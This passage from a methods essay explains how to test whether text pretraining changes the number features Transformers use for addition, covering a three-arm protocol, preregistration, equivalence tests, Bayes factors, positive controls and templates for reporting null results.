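With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. The copies need no training, so the test takes little compute. It can't replace several runs per arm, though, because it covers only one pretrained network.

### Making the claim specific

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) strengthen a vague hypothesis in steps. They start with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", where DNN means deep neural network and a feature-selective neuron responds mainly to a particular feature. It is unclear what would refute this. The second version predicts that such neurons exist, which is testable but easy to satisfy. The third predicts that ablating them will lower accuracy.

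The strongest version predicts that, on inputs that contain the feature, removing a neuron will reduce accuracy in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. It also includes the rival prediction that if networks rely more on directions spread across many neurons, removing those directions should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly requires claims about the causes of a model's failures to have a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. Even Leavitt and Morcos's strongest hypothesis doesn't quite meet the last requirement, because it doesn't specify how large a loss would count or which networks it covers.

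For single-token addition, a falsifiable claim might be that, in Transformers with about 300 million weights, pretraining on ordinary text raises the last-digit kappa of the number embeddings by more than 0.05 compared with pretraining on the same text with random numbers. The difference would also have to persist after 6 billion tokens of training on addition and hold on average across pretraining seeds.

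The claim specifies a feature (the last digit), a measure (kappa on held-out numbers), a direction, a minimum size and a training stage. The minimum kappa difference of 0.05 is small. With ten possible digits, it means that the probe gets about 45 more numbers right out of 1,000. Fu and colleagues found that switching only the optimiser, from AdamW to Muon, raised the last-digit kappa of their text-trained Transformer from 0.72 to 0.85. The arms therefore need the same optimiser, because using different ones could produce a difference more than twice the minimum.

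The claim also applies only to this size of network, this kind of text and this task. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes several ways a finding about one model might hold in another. A component might do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit at the same depth, connect to the same kinds of components or occupy a similar region of weight space.

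Trott measured when and where attention heads that attend to the previous token emerge in four sizes of Pythia, using nine seeds for each size. In all four, the heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied more. If other components behave the same way, claiming that a feature appears in layer 8 is riskier than claiming that it appears by a certain stage of training. Measuring the embedding table avoids this problem because it is in the same place in every network.

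### Five explanations and their predictions

Suppose the pretrained networks have a higher last-digit kappa than the from-scratch ones. At least five explanations are worth considering, and an experiment with three arms can distinguish most of them. Networks in the first arm are pretrained on ordinary text, those in the second are pretrained on text with resampled numbers (Fu and colleagues' Unigram Replace), and those in the third learn addition from random weights. Let A be the first arm's average kappa minus the second's, and B the second's minus the third's.

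| Explanation | A at the end | B at the end | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network reuses number features learned from text | Positive | Near zero | The first arm has the feature before it trains on addition |
| Only the scale of the pretrained weights helps | Near zero | Positive | Shuffled pretrained weights help just as much |
| The difference is temporary | Near zero | Near zero | A gap appears at early checkpoints and then closes |
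| The task fixes the features | Near zero | Near zero | Changing the task changes all three arms in the same way |
| The difference is seed variation | Either sign | Either sign | The gap is no larger than gaps within an arm, and new seeds don't reproduce it |

Some of these explanations can be true together. If the networks reuse number features and also benefit from the scale of the weights, both A and B will be positive. The third and fourth explanations also overlap, since a task that determines which features a network learns will eventually close any gap. But a gap can close for other reasons, such as weight decay, which might slowly erase an inherited feature that the task neither needs nor rules out.

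Fu and colleagues' nine-digit results favour the fourth explanation for long numbers. Choosing between the explanations is much harder for single-token addition, because Fu and colleagues didn't fine-tune a text-pretrained network on short sums.

### A protocol with three arms

The researcher draws five sets of random starting weights and trains three networks from each. She pretrains one on 10 billion tokens of ordinary text and one on the resampled version, and leaves the third without pretraining. She then trains all 15 on sums whose operands and answer are at most 999, so that every number is a single token. Each network gets the same optimiser, the same order of sums and 6 billion tokens of training, twice as long as Fu and colleagues' runs. The total is about 190 billion tokens, including 100 billion for pretraining.

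The first measurement is the last-digit kappa of the embedding table, with the probe tested on numbers it wasn't trained on. This test is too easy on its own, because the first arm may keep a readable last digit without using it to add.

The second measurement is therefore the effect of ablating the feature. The researcher averages the embeddings of all numbers that share a last digit, which gives ten averages whose differences span at most nine directions. The researcher then replaces the components of the operands' embeddings along those directions with their overall average, and leaves the table that scores the answers unchanged. The researcher repeats the probe to check that the last digit is no longer readable. If the network uses the feature, its answer to 123 + 456 should stay near 579 but often end in the wrong digit.

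The ablation needs a matched control. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that part of any ablation effect is unrelated to the particular variable removed, and that only the rest bears on the claim. The paper's checks also found that directions of equal length changed the activations by different amounts. The researcher should therefore choose nine random directions whose removal changes the embeddings by the same average amount as removing the variable. The specific ablation effect is the accuracy lost by removing the variable minus the accuracy lost by removing the random directions. A and B apply to this effect as they do to kappa, with a margin of 0.05, or five percentage points of accuracy.

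This ablation tests whether a trained network relies on the feature, but it can't show whether a network has to learn the feature in order to add. Leavitt and Morcos faced the same limit when they studied neurons that respond to particular classes of image. They addressed it by penalising that selectivity during training, and found that networks mostly didn't need it. If the first three arms show a large effect, it would be useful to add a fourth that applies a similar penalty to the last-digit feature while text-pretrained networks learn addition.

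The experiment can test the claim only if it passes two checks. First, the text-pretrained networks must have the last-digit feature before they train on addition, and the networks pretrained on resampled numbers must lack it. Fu and colleagues found kappas of 0.85 for the former and about zero for the latter. Second, at least four of the five networks in each arm must get 99% of held-out sums right by the end of training. Some networks may fail to do so, since one of Fu and colleagues' two from-scratch AdamW runs never learned to add unseen numbers. The main analysis includes every run, and its verdict stands only if it stays the same when the failed runs are left out.

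A third check is to run a probe for the remainder after division by 7 (mod 7) in all three arms, which shows how much kappa can differ between arms that lack the feature. When a network lacks the feature, the probe's kappa should be zero, but mod-7 probes in GPT-2-XL scored −0.13. One likely reason is that holding out a number makes its class slightly rarer among the training examples, which pushes the probe towards the other classes. An arm at −0.13 and an arm at zero would differ by more than the margin even though neither has the feature. This control suits only small networks, since the much larger DeepSeek-V3 had a mod-7 kappa of 0.84.

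### Reading A and B

The verdict on each difference depends on its confidence interval. The difference counts as positive if the whole interval is above 0.05, negative if it is all below −0.05, and negligible if it is all between those values. If the interval crosses either boundary, the difference is unresolved. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the language model Gemma, similarly fixed a threshold for a difference that matters and gave each prediction one of four verdicts based on its confidence interval.

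Estimating two differences on each of two measures gives four confidence intervals. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, each interval needs a confidence level of 98.75%. With five runs per arm and a standard deviation of σ between runs, each interval extends about 2σ on either side of the estimate, if the results are roughly normally distributed.

The following figures are invented for illustration, with σ = 0.02 for both measures:

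| Illustrative results | Last-digit kappa | Specific ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Text-pretrained | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Pretrained with resampled numbers | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| From scratch | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| A | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.80) | 0.39 (0.35 to 0.43) |
| B | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) |

Here A is positive on both measures, which confirms the claim about kappa and shows that the networks use the feature. B is unresolved because the intervals extend past 0.05, even though both estimates are only 0.02. The researcher can conclude that numbers in their usual context matter, but not that the rest of pretraining makes no difference.

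The decision table covers the other outcomes. It applies to each measure separately, once the experiment has passed its checks.

| A | B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negligible | Confirms the claim. The context of numbers in text accounts for nearly all of the effect |
| Positive | Positive | Confirms the claim, but something else in pretraining helps too, such as weight scale or extra training |
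| Positive | Negative | Confirms the claim as worded, but resampled numbers do harm. Check A + B before crediting ordinary text with a benefit |
| Positive | Unresolved | Confirms the claim. The rest of pretraining may or may not matter |
| Negligible | Positive | Refutes the claim. Pretraining helps, but not through the context of numbers. Test shuffled weights next |
| Negligible | Negligible | Refutes the claim. If all arms score high, the task teaches the feature. If all score low, addition training has removed it from the first arm |
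| Negligible | Negative | Refutes the claim. Both kinds of pretraining hold the feature back |
| Negligible | Unresolved | Refutes the claim. Other effects of pretraining remain possible |
| Negative | Any | Refutes the claim and suggests the opposite one, which needs new runs to test |
| Unresolved | Any | No verdict on the claim |

A + B, the first arm minus the third, is the total effect of ordinary pretraining. It matters most when A and B have opposite signs. If the three kappas were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.60, A would be 0.30 and B would be −0.30. Pretraining on ordinary text would then be better than pretraining on text with random numbers, but no better than skipping pretraining. The sum can also matter when A and B are both negligible, because two differences of 0.04 add up to 0.08, which is outside the margin.

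If A is positive for kappa but negligible for ablation, the text-pretrained networks have kept a feature but rely on it no more than the other networks do. This result confirms a claim about which features are present but refutes a claim about how the networks add. If A is negligible for kappa but positive for ablation, all the arms represent the last digit about equally well, but the text-pretrained networks rely on it more.

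To check whether the difference lasts, the researcher also measures A after 3 billion tokens of addition, in short side runs where the learning rate decays to zero. If A is positive at 3 billion tokens and negligible at 6 billion, the difference was temporary. If A falls from 0.60 to 0.20, the difference could still disappear with more training, so the claim holds only for the stage of training stated in the claim.

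### What to fix before the runs start

A decision table is only useful if researchers can't adjust the analysis until the result falls in the desired row. Preregistration prevents this because researchers record their hypotheses, design and analysis on a public site, with a time stamp, before the experiment. It is common in medicine and psychology, but van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, found only four papers in the main archive of research on natural language processing that mentioned it.

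Fixing the analysis plan in advance can remove a lot of freedom in how results are interpreted. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) analysed one well-known task in GPT-2-small in many defensible ways and measured how often the resulting claim about the circuit changed. The rate was 0.73, or 0.57 when the claim left out the circuit's size. The study fixed its own plan and exclusions in advance and drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes, so that neither could later be presented as a surprise.

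For the addition protocol, the plan should settle the following points:

- Exclusions: a run is left out only for a technical fault, such as a corrupted file, and the researcher decides this before seeing any kappa. A failure to learn isn't a technical fault.
- Layers: the embedding table is the only place that counts towards the verdict. Results from other layers go in a separate, exploratory part of the paper.
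- Probes: the plan fixes the type of probe, the split between training and held-out numbers, the range of penalties, and the rule for choosing among them.
- Tuning: *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends stating the range of settings to search, or the tuning method. The search should use task accuracy and seeds that don't appear in the main experiment.
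- Stopping: training ends at 6 billion tokens in every arm. The study ends at five runs per arm, unless the plan allows one extension and divides the 5% error rate between the two analyses.
- Multiple tests: the four intervals for A and B share the error rate. Adding a second feature would make eight, at 99.4% each.

The rule for when to stop adding runs is easy to overlook. A researcher who checks A after every new run and stops as soon as it is positive will find false effects far more than 5% of the time.

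The plan should also allow for an experiment that can't answer the question. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive pretraining, lists each of its registered predictions as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never reclassifies an unscoreable one. It also registered results that would count against its ideas, and two of the seven that applied occurred. A third result had little chance to occur, because the check on one instrument passed in only one of three seeds. In the addition study, if three of the from-scratch runs never learn to add, B is unscoreable, however large the gap in kappa.

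Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept deviations from the plan as long as the final paper lists and explains them. They also recommend registered reports, where a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. That would suit paired comparisons well, since a study that finds no effect of pretraining may otherwise be hard to publish.

Preregistration can't fix a measure that doesn't test the claim. In 2024 a researcher could have registered a plan to look for Fourier spikes, followed it exactly and wrongly concluded that any network with spikes had learned last digits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, and separates it from ordinary error from seeds, datasets and uncorrected tests. A careful plan helps most with ordinary error. It also can't help researchers choose between incompatible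 explanations that fit the same network equally well.

### Keeping exploratory runs separate

Most of the ideas in this protocol came from exploration. Zhou and colleagues found the waves by looking at what each layer of a fine-tuned network contributed, and they might have missed them under a plan that allowed only measurements specified in advance. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who say of their own work that "we have learned so much by looking at the data." *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses, not to test them.

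A stronger objection is that the field may not be ready for confirmatory studies. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in much of language processing have observed effects they have no theory to explain, so it might be reasonable to develop theories first. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) raises the related worry that if preregistered papers are easier to publish, supervisors will steer students towards confirmatory projects. Both concerns seem fair for a new question, such as which features a pretrained network might carry over to an unfamiliar task. They apply less to addition, where the feature, the measure and the rival explanations have already been proposed.

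*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) explains that presenting an exploratory result as if the researcher had predicted it makes readers too confident, intentionally or not, because such findings are more likely to be false positives. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that most experiments in the field are exploratory but look confirmatory, particularly when researchers try many variants of a method and then run a significance test on the result.

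In the addition study, exploration can come before the main runs. Two or three pilot networks per arm can show which optimiser lets the from-scratch arm learn to add, how much kappa varies between runs, and whether the ablation works. The main analysis then excludes those networks and their seeds. If the pilots suggest that σ is 0.07, five runs per arm can confirm an effect as large as 0.76, but they have almost no chance of showing that a difference is negligible.

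Exploration after the main runs is just as useful if the researcher labels it as exploration and treats its findings as predictions for new networks. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely predict anything about a model before training it. Fu and colleagues' base experiments offer a chance to make such predictions. Their explanation implies that networks learn remainders only if the base splits into factors with no common divisor. Probes should therefore find remainders for 2, 7 and 14 in base 14, which is 2 × 7, but stay at chance in base 9, which splits only into 3 × 3. A researcher could register both predictions before training any networks, and either could be wrong.

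## What can be concluded when no difference is found?

The explanation that Fu and colleagues give implies that probes will find no remainders for base 9, so it predicts a null result. A paired study can also end in a null result, when a test finds no significant difference between the arms. This doesn't show that pretraining made no difference to the features. Researchers calculate a p-value by assuming that there is no difference, so a high p-value only means that the data would be unsurprising if that assumption were true.

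The data may fit a real difference just as well as they fit no difference. Suppose five pretrained networks have an average last-digit kappa 0.02 higher than five from-scratch ones, with a standard error of 0.03. The p-value is about 0.52, yet the true difference could easily be 0.07, less than two standard errors from the estimate.

Researchers in other fields often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant test. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, cites an estimate that around half of scientific papers make this mistake.

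### Six causes of a null result

A non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference or that the study couldn't detect one, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain. A study of network features can miss a difference in at least five ways:

| Cause | Example in an addition study | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few runs | The interval includes differences large enough to matter | Calculate the number of runs needed beforehand |
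| Insensitive measure | Two networks have similar Fourier spectra but very different kappas | Plant a known difference and try to detect it |
| Wrong layer or stage | The embedding tables match but later layers differ, or a gap closes before the last checkpoint | Measure several layers and checkpoints |
| Poor task training | Neither arm has learned to add, so neither has formed the feature | Require a minimum accuracy on held-out sums |
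| Opposite effects that cancel | Pretraining raises kappa in some conditions and lowers it in others | Report each run and condition separately |
| Real agreement | The arms have nearly the same kappa | Test for equivalence once the other checks have passed |

Even a good measure can understate or miss a difference between networks if it targets the wrong feature. Fu and colleagues pretrained one network on text arranged so that no sequence contained more than one number. Its kappa was lower than that of a network trained on the original text, by 0.10 for odd versus even and by 0.40 for the last digit. A study that tested only remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 would have found almost no difference, because both networks score near chance on those.

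In the same paper, two effects partly cancel. Switching the optimiser from AdamW to Muon raised the last-digit kappa by 0.08 in Gated DeltaNet and lowered it by 0.03 in Mamba-2, so the average change across these two recurrent architectures is only 0.02. The fall in Mamba-2 could be noise, but the average would hide the rise in Gated DeltaNet either way. Effects can also cancel within an arm. If half the pretrained networks have a kappa of 1 and half have 0, their average matches that of a from-scratch arm in which every network has 0.5.

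### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test can show that a difference is too small to matter, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. The test reverses the usual assumption of no difference. The researcher assumes that the arms differ by at least a chosen equivalence margin, M, and checks whether the data contradict this.

The standard method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. If d is the observed difference and SE is its standard error, the researcher calculates

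t_L = (d + M)/SE and t_U = (d − M)/SE.

A large positive t_L is evidence against a true difference of −M or lower, and a large negative t_U is evidence against one of +M or higher. The arms count as equivalent only if both tests are significant at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −M and M. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test uses 5% in one tail. (The three-arm protocol needs wider intervals because it draws four conclusions from one experiment.)

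With a margin of 0.05, the five-run example gives t_L = 2.33 (p = 0.024) and t_U = −1.00 (p = 0.17). The researcher can rule out that the pretrained arm is lower by 0.05 or more, but not that it is higher by that much. The 90% interval is 0.02 ± 1.86 × 0.03, or about −0.036 to 0.076, which extends past the 0.05 margin, so the result is inconclusive.

Now suppose each arm has twenty runs, with the same average difference and the same spread between runs. The standard error falls to 0.015, so t_U is −2.00 (p = 0.026) and t_L is 4.67 (p below 0.001). The interval is about −0.005 to 0.045, which supports equivalence.

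An ordinary test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes, which these invented results illustrate:

| Difference | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 0.05? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.036 to 0.076 | No | No | Inconclusive |
| 0.02 | −0.005 to 0.045 | No | Yes | Any difference is negligible |
| 0.02 | 0.012 to 0.028 | Yes | Yes | There is a difference, but it is negligible |
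| 0.06 | 0.035 to 0.085 | Yes | No | There is a difference, and it may or may not be negligible |

Five runs per arm could not have shown equivalence in this example even if the observed difference had been exactly zero. The interval extends 0.056 on either side of the estimate, which is more than the margin. Lakens gives an approximate formula for the number of runs needed in each arm if the true difference is zero:

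n = 2(z_α + z_β/2)² / (M/σ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, and the two z values depend on the error rate and on the chance of success the researcher wants. For a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success, the top line is about 17. The standard errors in the example imply that σ is 0.047, so n is about 16.

If the true difference is 0.02, it is closer to the margin, and an 80% chance of success takes about 31 runs per arm. Twenty would give only about a 60% chance. Copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint don't count as separate runs, so a study this large may be practical only with a smaller network.

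### Choosing a margin

Researchers have to fix the margin before the experiment. Otherwise, in the five-run example, they could look at the interval first, choose a margin of 0.08, and declare the arms equivalent.

One way to justify a margin is to compare it with the variation between seeds. If σ is 0.047, two networks from the same arm differ in kappa by about 0.05 on average. With a margin of 0.05, pretraining therefore counts as negligible if its average effect is no larger than the typical gap between two runs that differ only in seed.

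Seed variation isn't a sufficient justification, because a noisy or insensitive measure can make a large loss look small. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* used the distance between BERT models with different pretraining seeds as a threshold for a detectable difference. The experiment then deleted directions from the model's last layer, starting with the weakest, until the change exceeded that threshold. It also measured how well a probe could still read the sentiment of a sentence:

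| Measure | Share of directions deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |

The probe's accuracy started at 80%, and guessing gives 50%. A researcher who set the CKA margin only from differences between seeds would call two representations equivalent even if one had lost more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. Projection-weighted canonical correlation detected the loss earliest, but it is too sensitive to differences between seeds. By this measure, the seventh layers of two models trained from different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

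The margin should therefore also depend on behaviour. In back pain research, for example, the smallest difference that matters is 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, because patients start to report feeling slightly better at that point (*Making 'null effects' informative*). For addition, the researcher can damage the last-digit feature by increasing amounts in spare networks and record how accuracy changes. If the smallest accuracy loss of interest is one percentage point, and accuracy falls by that much when kappa falls by 0.15, the margin should be at most 0.15. The safest choice is the smaller of the seed-based and behaviour-based margins.

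The same measurements can test whether a feature explains a gap in accuracy. Tomek and colleagues describe a drug that halves a muscle's force, possibly by making the muscle more acidic. If halving the force would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, a study could set its margin at 0.1, and a change smaller than that would rule out acidity as a sufficient explanation. Likewise, if the from-scratch networks are five points less accurate but their kappa is equivalent to the pretrained networks' kappa within a behaviour-based margin, the researcher has to look for another cause of the gap.

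Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for choosing a margin set it to the smallest effect their budget lets them test. In the example, this would be about 0.1 with five runs per arm. That margin accurately describes what the study can rule out, but a difference of 0.09 could still matter.

In a replication, the margin can be the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, because that study would probably have missed anything smaller. This margin can't be calculated for the 2024 comparison of GPT-2-XL networks because Zhou and colleagues did not report the spread between runs.

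### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. For a null result, it is

BF = P(data, if there is no difference) / P(data, if there is a difference).

A Bayes factor can measure how strongly the data favour no difference over a difference. *Replication of null results* explains that a value above 1 favours no difference and a value close to 1 favours neither hypothesis. Halsey cites a recommendation to treat a value of 3 as moderate evidence for no difference and 10 as strong evidence.

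To calculate the Bayes factor, the researcher has to state how large a difference would probably be if there were one. If she expects differences to follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10, the Bayes factor in the five-run example is about 2.8 in favor of no difference, just short of moderate evidence. It falls to 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05 and rises to 8.1 with 0.30. She should therefore choose the distribution beforehand and report how much the result depends on it.

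In the twenty-run example, the equivalence test has gone from inconclusive to positive, but the Bayes factor is still 2.8. It hasn't changed because the extra runs have two effects that happen to balance here. They are evidence against large differences, but they also make an estimate of 0.02 harder to reconcile with a true difference of exactly zero.

An equivalence test usually suits this comparison better than a Bayes factor, because pretrained and from-scratch networks are unlikely to be identical in any measurement. A Bayes factor makes more sense when a theory predicts exactly no effect. *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* criticises equivalence tests because they can declare two treatments equivalent even when the confidence interval for their difference excludes zero, but that is only a problem if "equivalent" means "identical".

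### Planting a known difference

Equivalence tests and Bayes factors can't correct for a measure that misses the feature. If a probe is so poor that it scores zero on every network, both arms will have the same kappa and the interval will be extremely narrow. The researcher therefore also needs a positive control, a case with a known difference that the procedure should detect.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, used positive controls to test five ways of visualising what an image network responds to. They trained 12 ordinary ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their seeds and compared them with 24 networks with known abnormalities. For each input image, they calculated

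anomaly score = average distance to the ordinary networks' visualisations / average distance between those visualisations.

A method detected an abnormal network if its score, averaged over 50 images, was higher than that of every ordinary network.

All five methods detected the networks trained on very noisy images. None detected the three networks trained without images from one class, although those networks misclassified every image from that class. None detected a network trained on photographs with blurred faces either. Detection rates for networks with hidden triggers (patterns of pixels that make them misclassify an image) ranged from 17% to 100% across the methods.

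Denain and Steinhardt note that their test was easy because the ordinary networks differed only by seed. Passing it is therefore weak evidence that a method is sensitive, while failing is strong evidence that it isn't. But they also suggest that one method may have missed the absent class because classes share most of their features, so removing one barely changes the network's features. If so, the method didn't fail, because there was little difference in the features to find. Researchers can change the training data to create a difference in behaviour, but they don't know how much this changes the features.

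For the addition study, the researcher can plant a difference of known size directly in the embedding table. She chooses a random fraction q of the numbers and replaces the part of each embedding that encodes the last digit with the part for a random digit. The probe can then only guess for those numbers, so

new kappa ≈ (1 − q) × old kappa.

If kappa starts at 0.90, changing 5.6% of the numbers lowers it to about 0.85, a difference equal to the margin.

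To test the whole procedure, she randomly splits the networks from one arm into two groups and plants the difference in one of them. A colleague who doesn't know which group that is then analyses both, following every step of the plan from tuning the probe to calculating the interval. She repeats this with new splits to measure how often the procedure detects the difference. With σ at 0.047, an ordinary test at the 5% level should detect it about 30% of the time with five networks per group, 60% with ten and 90% with twenty. Splits with no planted difference should produce a significant result about 5% of the time.

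This control tests the measurement and the statistics, but not whether the training would produce a difference. To test that, the researcher can plant the difference in the pretraining data. Fu and colleagues' network had a last-digit kappa of 0.77 when trained on text with at most eight numbers per sequence, compared with 0.85 when trained on the original text. This gap of 0.08 is close to the margin, so it is a much harder test than Unigram Replace, which lowers kappa to about zero. The researcher would need several pretraining runs on each dataset to confirm the size of the gap.

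Before a null result can support the claim that two networks share a mechanism, the method has to be tested on networks whose mechanisms are known. *Tracr* (2023) describes a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a Transformer, so a researcher can build two networks that compute the same answers by different steps. But most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero, unlike those in trained networks. *InterpBench* (2024) provides trained Transformers that implement known circuits and have weights and activations similar to those of ordinary networks. If a patching or ablation procedure can't distinguish two known mechanisms in such test networks, its failure to distinguish the pretrained and from-scratch networks is only weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

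### A null result from feature visualisation

Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2022) reported a null result for pretraining in an appendix to *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*. They took five ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had pretrained on ImageNet from different starting weights, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, and trained five more from scratch. They estimated a distribution of plausible weights around each trained network, from which they could draw slightly different versions of the network.

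They then produced a feature visualisation for each version, an image adjusted step by step to raise the network's output for the class "truck" as far as possible. A separate encoder network converted each image into a vector z, and they measured the spread of the T vectors in each arm:

FVVar = (1/T) Σ ‖z_t − z̄‖²,

where z̄ is the average vector. The images from the two arms looked alike, the vectors formed similar clusters in a two-dimensional plot, and FVVar was similar. They concluded that pretraining doesn't significantly affect the distribution of visualisations.

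One strength of the design is that the five pretrained networks come from five separate pretraining runs, so the result doesn't depend on one checkpoint. But Grinwald and colleagues report no significance test, equivalence margin or confidence interval for this comparison. They also don't give either arm's accuracy on CIFAR-10, so readers can't check whether both had learned the task equally well.

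A larger problem is that FVVar measures the spread within an arm, not the distance between arms. Suppose the vectors were single numbers: 1, 2 and 3 in the pretrained arm, and 11, 12 and 13 in the from-scratch arm. FVVar would be 0.67 in both, although the arms have no values in common. The measure suited the paper's main question, how the variety of visualisations depends on training method and network width, but it can't support the claim that both arms learn the same features.

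The visualisations do give some information about what a network uses. In another experiment, six of ten versions of a network misclassified a photograph of a farm, and most of their visualisations for "farm" contained animals. When the researchers pasted a small sheep into the photograph, all ten classified it correctly. So similar truck images are some evidence that the two arms use similar features to recognise trucks. But these images reflect only the final output for one of ten classes, and hidden layers with different features could produce similar images. The encoder was also trained to ignore changes in colour, cropping and mirror reversal, so it could miss such differences.

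A better analysis could be based on the anomaly score that Denain and Steinhardt used. The researcher encodes all the images with the same encoder, then divides the average distance between arms by the average distance within arms. The values above give a ratio of 10/1.33, or 7.5, whereas a ratio near 1 would indicate no separation. A permutation test on the ten networks can show whether the ratio is higher than expected by chance. To claim equivalence, the researcher would also need to set a margin for the ratio, test more classes, examine hidden layers as well as the output, and show that the visualisations can detect a planted difference.

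The existing result shows only that, for one CIFAR-10 class, visualisations from five pretrained and five from-scratch networks looked similar and had a similar spread.

### What to report

Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal features. The two groups among Juneja and colleagues' copies of BERT were almost equally accurate on ordinary sentences but treated trick pairs very differently. Similar representations don't imply equal mechanisms either, because a network can represent a feature without using it, and CKA can miss a weak feature that matters. The wording of a null result should therefore match what the researcher measured. In these templates, n is the number of independent runs per arm, M is the margin, and L and U are the ends of the 90% interval:

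| Result | Template sentence |
|---|---|
| Inconclusive | "With n runs per arm, the 90% interval for the difference was L to U, so we cannot rule out a difference larger than M." |
| Failed positive control | "We found no difference, but our procedure also missed a planted difference of M, so this result is uninformative." |
| Equal accuracy | "Held-out accuracy was equivalent within M percentage points. We make no claim about the networks' features." |
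| Equal score for one feature | "At this layer and stage of training, probe scores for this feature were equivalent within M. Our procedure detected a planted difference of M in 90% of trials." |
| Similar representations | "Similarity between the arms was within M of similarity within them. We did not test whether the networks use the same mechanism." |
| Equal effect of an intervention | "Removing this feature reduced accuracy by equivalent amounts, within M percentage points. Other parts of the mechanism may differ." |
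| Equivalence on one task | "The arms were equivalent within M on this task, with this architecture and pretraining data. We have not tested other tasks." |

Equivalence on one task is also weak evidence for universality. From-scratch networks trained on Fu and colleagues' nine-digit sums converged on the same remainder features, but those trained on short sums did not.

A broader claim requires showing equivalence on every task it covers, with the tasks chosen before the results are known. If each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the arms really agree, the chance that all five succeed is only 33%. Raising that to 80% requires about a 96% chance of success on each test, which takes more runs per task than a single comparison would.
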